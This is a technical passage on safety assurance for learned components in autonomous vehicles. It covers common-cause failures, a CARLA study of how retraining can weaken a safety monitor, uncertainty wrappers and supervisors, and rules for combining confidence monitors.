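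The calculation does not account for common causes that the analyst has not listed. For example, if the barrier compares the reading with a map that is older than the city's new sign, the new sign causes both the classifier and the map check to fail, even in perfect weather. An analyst who doesn't know how the failures depend on each other can say only that the probability of a joint failure is no greater than the smallest of the separate probabilities. If the accepted-error rate and the barrier's failure probability are both 0.01, the joint probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.01, whereas assuming independence gives 0.0001.

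Engineers can test for dependence by replaying the recorded accepted errors to the barrier. If the barrier fails independently, it should fail on about one accepted error in 100, and the chance of five or more failures in 100 is only about 3 in 1,000. Zero failures in 100 would not establish independence, because by the rule of three the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability would still be about 3%.

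The design can reduce common causes of failure. Delseny and colleagues list several ways redundant learned components can differ, including their training data, type of model, software framework, sensors and hardware. Each difference protects against a different shared fault, such as a corrupted training set or a blinded camera. They add that it is hard to estimate how far such differences prevent common failures. Ferreira and colleagues point out that backup sensors help when a sensor fails, but not when the camera clearly shows something unusual, such as an overturned truck. They also recommend testing a monitor separately against each threat found in the safety analysis, because its ability to detect errors can vary between threats.

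### Further training and the monitor's effectiveness

A monitor's success rate depends on which hazards the component creates, and further training changes those hazards. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it an "illusory" solution to measure the component and its monitor separately and multiply the results. This method would take much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly.

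They tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car. A monitor without machine learning tracked obstacles by lidar, which the network did not use, and triggered an emergency brake when the car came too close to one. The researchers saved the network at five points in its training and ran each version, C1 to C5, through the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered every combination of 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

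Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded run and allowed the monitor to brake in the last two seconds before the crash, so they could identify exactly which crashes it prevented. The table compares C2 and C5, the two versions that crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 | C5 | Share prevented by monitor, C2 | C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 | C5 |
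|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

C5 drove better than C2 at every level of traffic, but with the monitor added, the car crashed more often with C5 than with C2. Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate was 0.174 per kilometre with C5 and 0.154 with C2. An analyst who had measured the monitor with C2 and assumed it would work equally well with C5 would have predicted a rate of 0.107 for C5, 39% too low.

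Over 100 km of default traffic, C2 would cause 50 crashes, of which the monitor would prevent 38 and miss 12. C5 would cause 29, of which the monitor would prevent between 16 and 17 and miss between 12 and 13. The extra training therefore removed about 21 crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and did not reduce the number that it would miss.

The comparison between C2 and C5 is the least favourable to further training. With the monitor on, C5 crashed less often than C1, C3 and C4 at all four levels. The cars also crashed every few kilometres, and the replay method prevented false alarms from causing accidents. Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the numbers apply to real vehicles. They conclude that a safety argument cannot assume that this effect is rare or impossible, and that engineers must assess the component and its monitor together after every change.

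A confidence threshold is a monitor too, and retraining can weaken it in the same way. Suppose an update corrects 200 of the sign classifier's 500 errors, all of them among the 400 that the threshold used to reject. The error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the 100 accepted errors remain, so the probability that a wrong output passes the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33. An analyst who kept the 0.2 would enter an accepted-error rate of 0.6% when the true rate is still 1%. An update therefore requires a new audit, and a bound from three million outputs of the old classifier doesn't apply to the new one.

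### What an uncertainty wrapper guarantees

An uncertainty wrapper's decision tree groups inputs by factors such as rain, and its leaves can serve as the operating conditions in the repaired fault tree. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, a wrapper's uncertainty estimate for a leaf is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong output, at a confidence level the engineer chooses.

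With the binomial bound, a leaf with no errors in 1,000 images has an uncertainty of 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a leaf with no errors in 30 images has an uncertainty of 9.5%. The higher value reflects the lack of evidence and does not mean that the classifier is poor in that condition. Groß, Adler and colleagues make the same distinction at the extremes, where an uncertainty of 100% means that nobody knows whether the output is wrong and a failure probability of 100% means that it certainly is.

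A fault tree that uses such bounds overstates the expected risk, which is acceptable as a margin of safety. But the 95% confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 20 leaves, on average one bound could be too low. An engineer who wants all 20 bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence can calculate each at 99.75%, which requires about twice as many error-free images for the same bound.

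The estimated uncertainty can jump at the boundary between two leaves, for example when the distance in a pedestrian detector's wrapper changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* compared five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes, and random forests, which average many decision trees, gave the most promising Brier scores. All five were harder to interpret and took longer to run. Hard boundaries have an advantage for a risk model because they place each input in exactly one state with one bound.

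Wrappers can also combine successive readings of one sign. Groß, Kläs and colleagues discuss multiplying the uncertainties, taking the highest in the series, or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest is valid only if no estimate is ever too low, and it tends to select the estimates that are too low. Their own wrapper treats the whole series as one input. It measures how many readings agree with the combined output, how long the series is, how many different classes appear in it and how much certainty has accumulated, and it learns from labelled series how these four quantities relate to error.

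The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can be transferred to other fields. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on flow cytometry, a technique for measuring cells, where a person decides how to use each result given its stated uncertainty.

### Acting on a bound

The car needs a rule for acting on the bound. The simplest of the four designs by Groß, Adler and colleagues is an *uncertainty supervisor*, which replaces an output with a safe default if the output's uncertainty exceeds a limit. In their example, one vehicle follows another at a short distance and can drive closer if the leader is on a slippery road, because the leader then takes longer to stop.

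At 20 metres per second, a leading vehicle needs about 51 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and about 23 metres with a coefficient of 0.9. If a neural network estimates 0.4 when the true value is 0.9, the following vehicle's gap is 28 metres too short. Estimates that are too low are therefore dangerous, so the supervisor replaces any doubtful estimate with the highest coefficient that can occur. Rejecting an estimate then lengthens the gap rather than creating a danger, so rejected estimates contribute almost nothing to the fault tree calculation.

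A sign classifier rarely has a safe default. The car could assume the lowest speed limit for the type of road, but sudden braking is also risky.

In a second design, the limit depends on the situation, since a collision at low speed does less damage. Here Groß, Adler and colleagues cite a warning in ISO 26262 against describing situations in so much detail that the required safety level drops inappropriately. The other two designs use a range of possible values with an uncertainty for each, so the car can choose a value that is just cautious enough instead of assuming the worst case.

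If several estimates are uncertain, engineers can divide the permitted uncertainty among them. This is safe even if the errors depend on each other, because the probability of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual error probabilities.

### Combining several monitors

A vehicle usually has several monitors, each checking one assumption behind its safety case. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose combining them with a logical formula. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. If it has detected an obstacle, its distance estimate must be accurate. If it has detected none, the distance is irrelevant, but the detector must not have missed anything. The formula includes only the assumptions that matter in the current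 case, which avoids needless alarms.

The probabilities in the formula cannot simply be multiplied, because murky water can cause a missed obstacle, a false alarm and a wrong distance at the same time. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose one joint probability model for all the assumptions about the same component.

In a later paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, prove guarantees for simple rules. If two assumptions must both hold, one rule multiplies the confidence of their monitors. Let x be the product, and let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors. Given certain independence assumptions, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

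$$\max(0,\, x - e_1)\cdot \max(0,\, x - e_2)$$

With a combined confidence of 0.99 and calibration errors of 0.01, the guaranteed probability is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. The chance of a violation could therefore be almost 4%, rather than the stated 1%. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, a stated confidence of 0.5 guarantees a probability of only 0.25.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause makes the independent estimate too cautious. If each holds with probability 0.9, the independent estimate is 0.81, but if one cause violates both or neither, the true probability is 0.9. Their warning is correct for redundant parts, of which only one has to work. If two sensors each have a reliability of 0.9, the vehicle has no working sensor 1% of the time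 if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they only fail together, for example in fog. In a fault tree, a common cause therefore makes the independent calculation too optimistic at an AND gate and too pessimistic at an OR gate.

The 2021 paper tested the rules on a small car that must climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle. For the car, the two monitors' confidence had calibration errors of 0.285 and 0.241 relative to actual safety, while the product of the two had an error of 0.129. For the underwater vehicle, the errors were 0.111 and 0.239 for the single monitors and 0.107 for the product, a negligible gain over the better monitor. In its worst range of scores, the product still overestimated safety by about 18 percentage points on both tasks. Squaring the product removed this overestimate for the underwater vehicle but raised the average calibration error from 0.107 to 0.239,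 because the combined monitor then underestimated safety much of the time.
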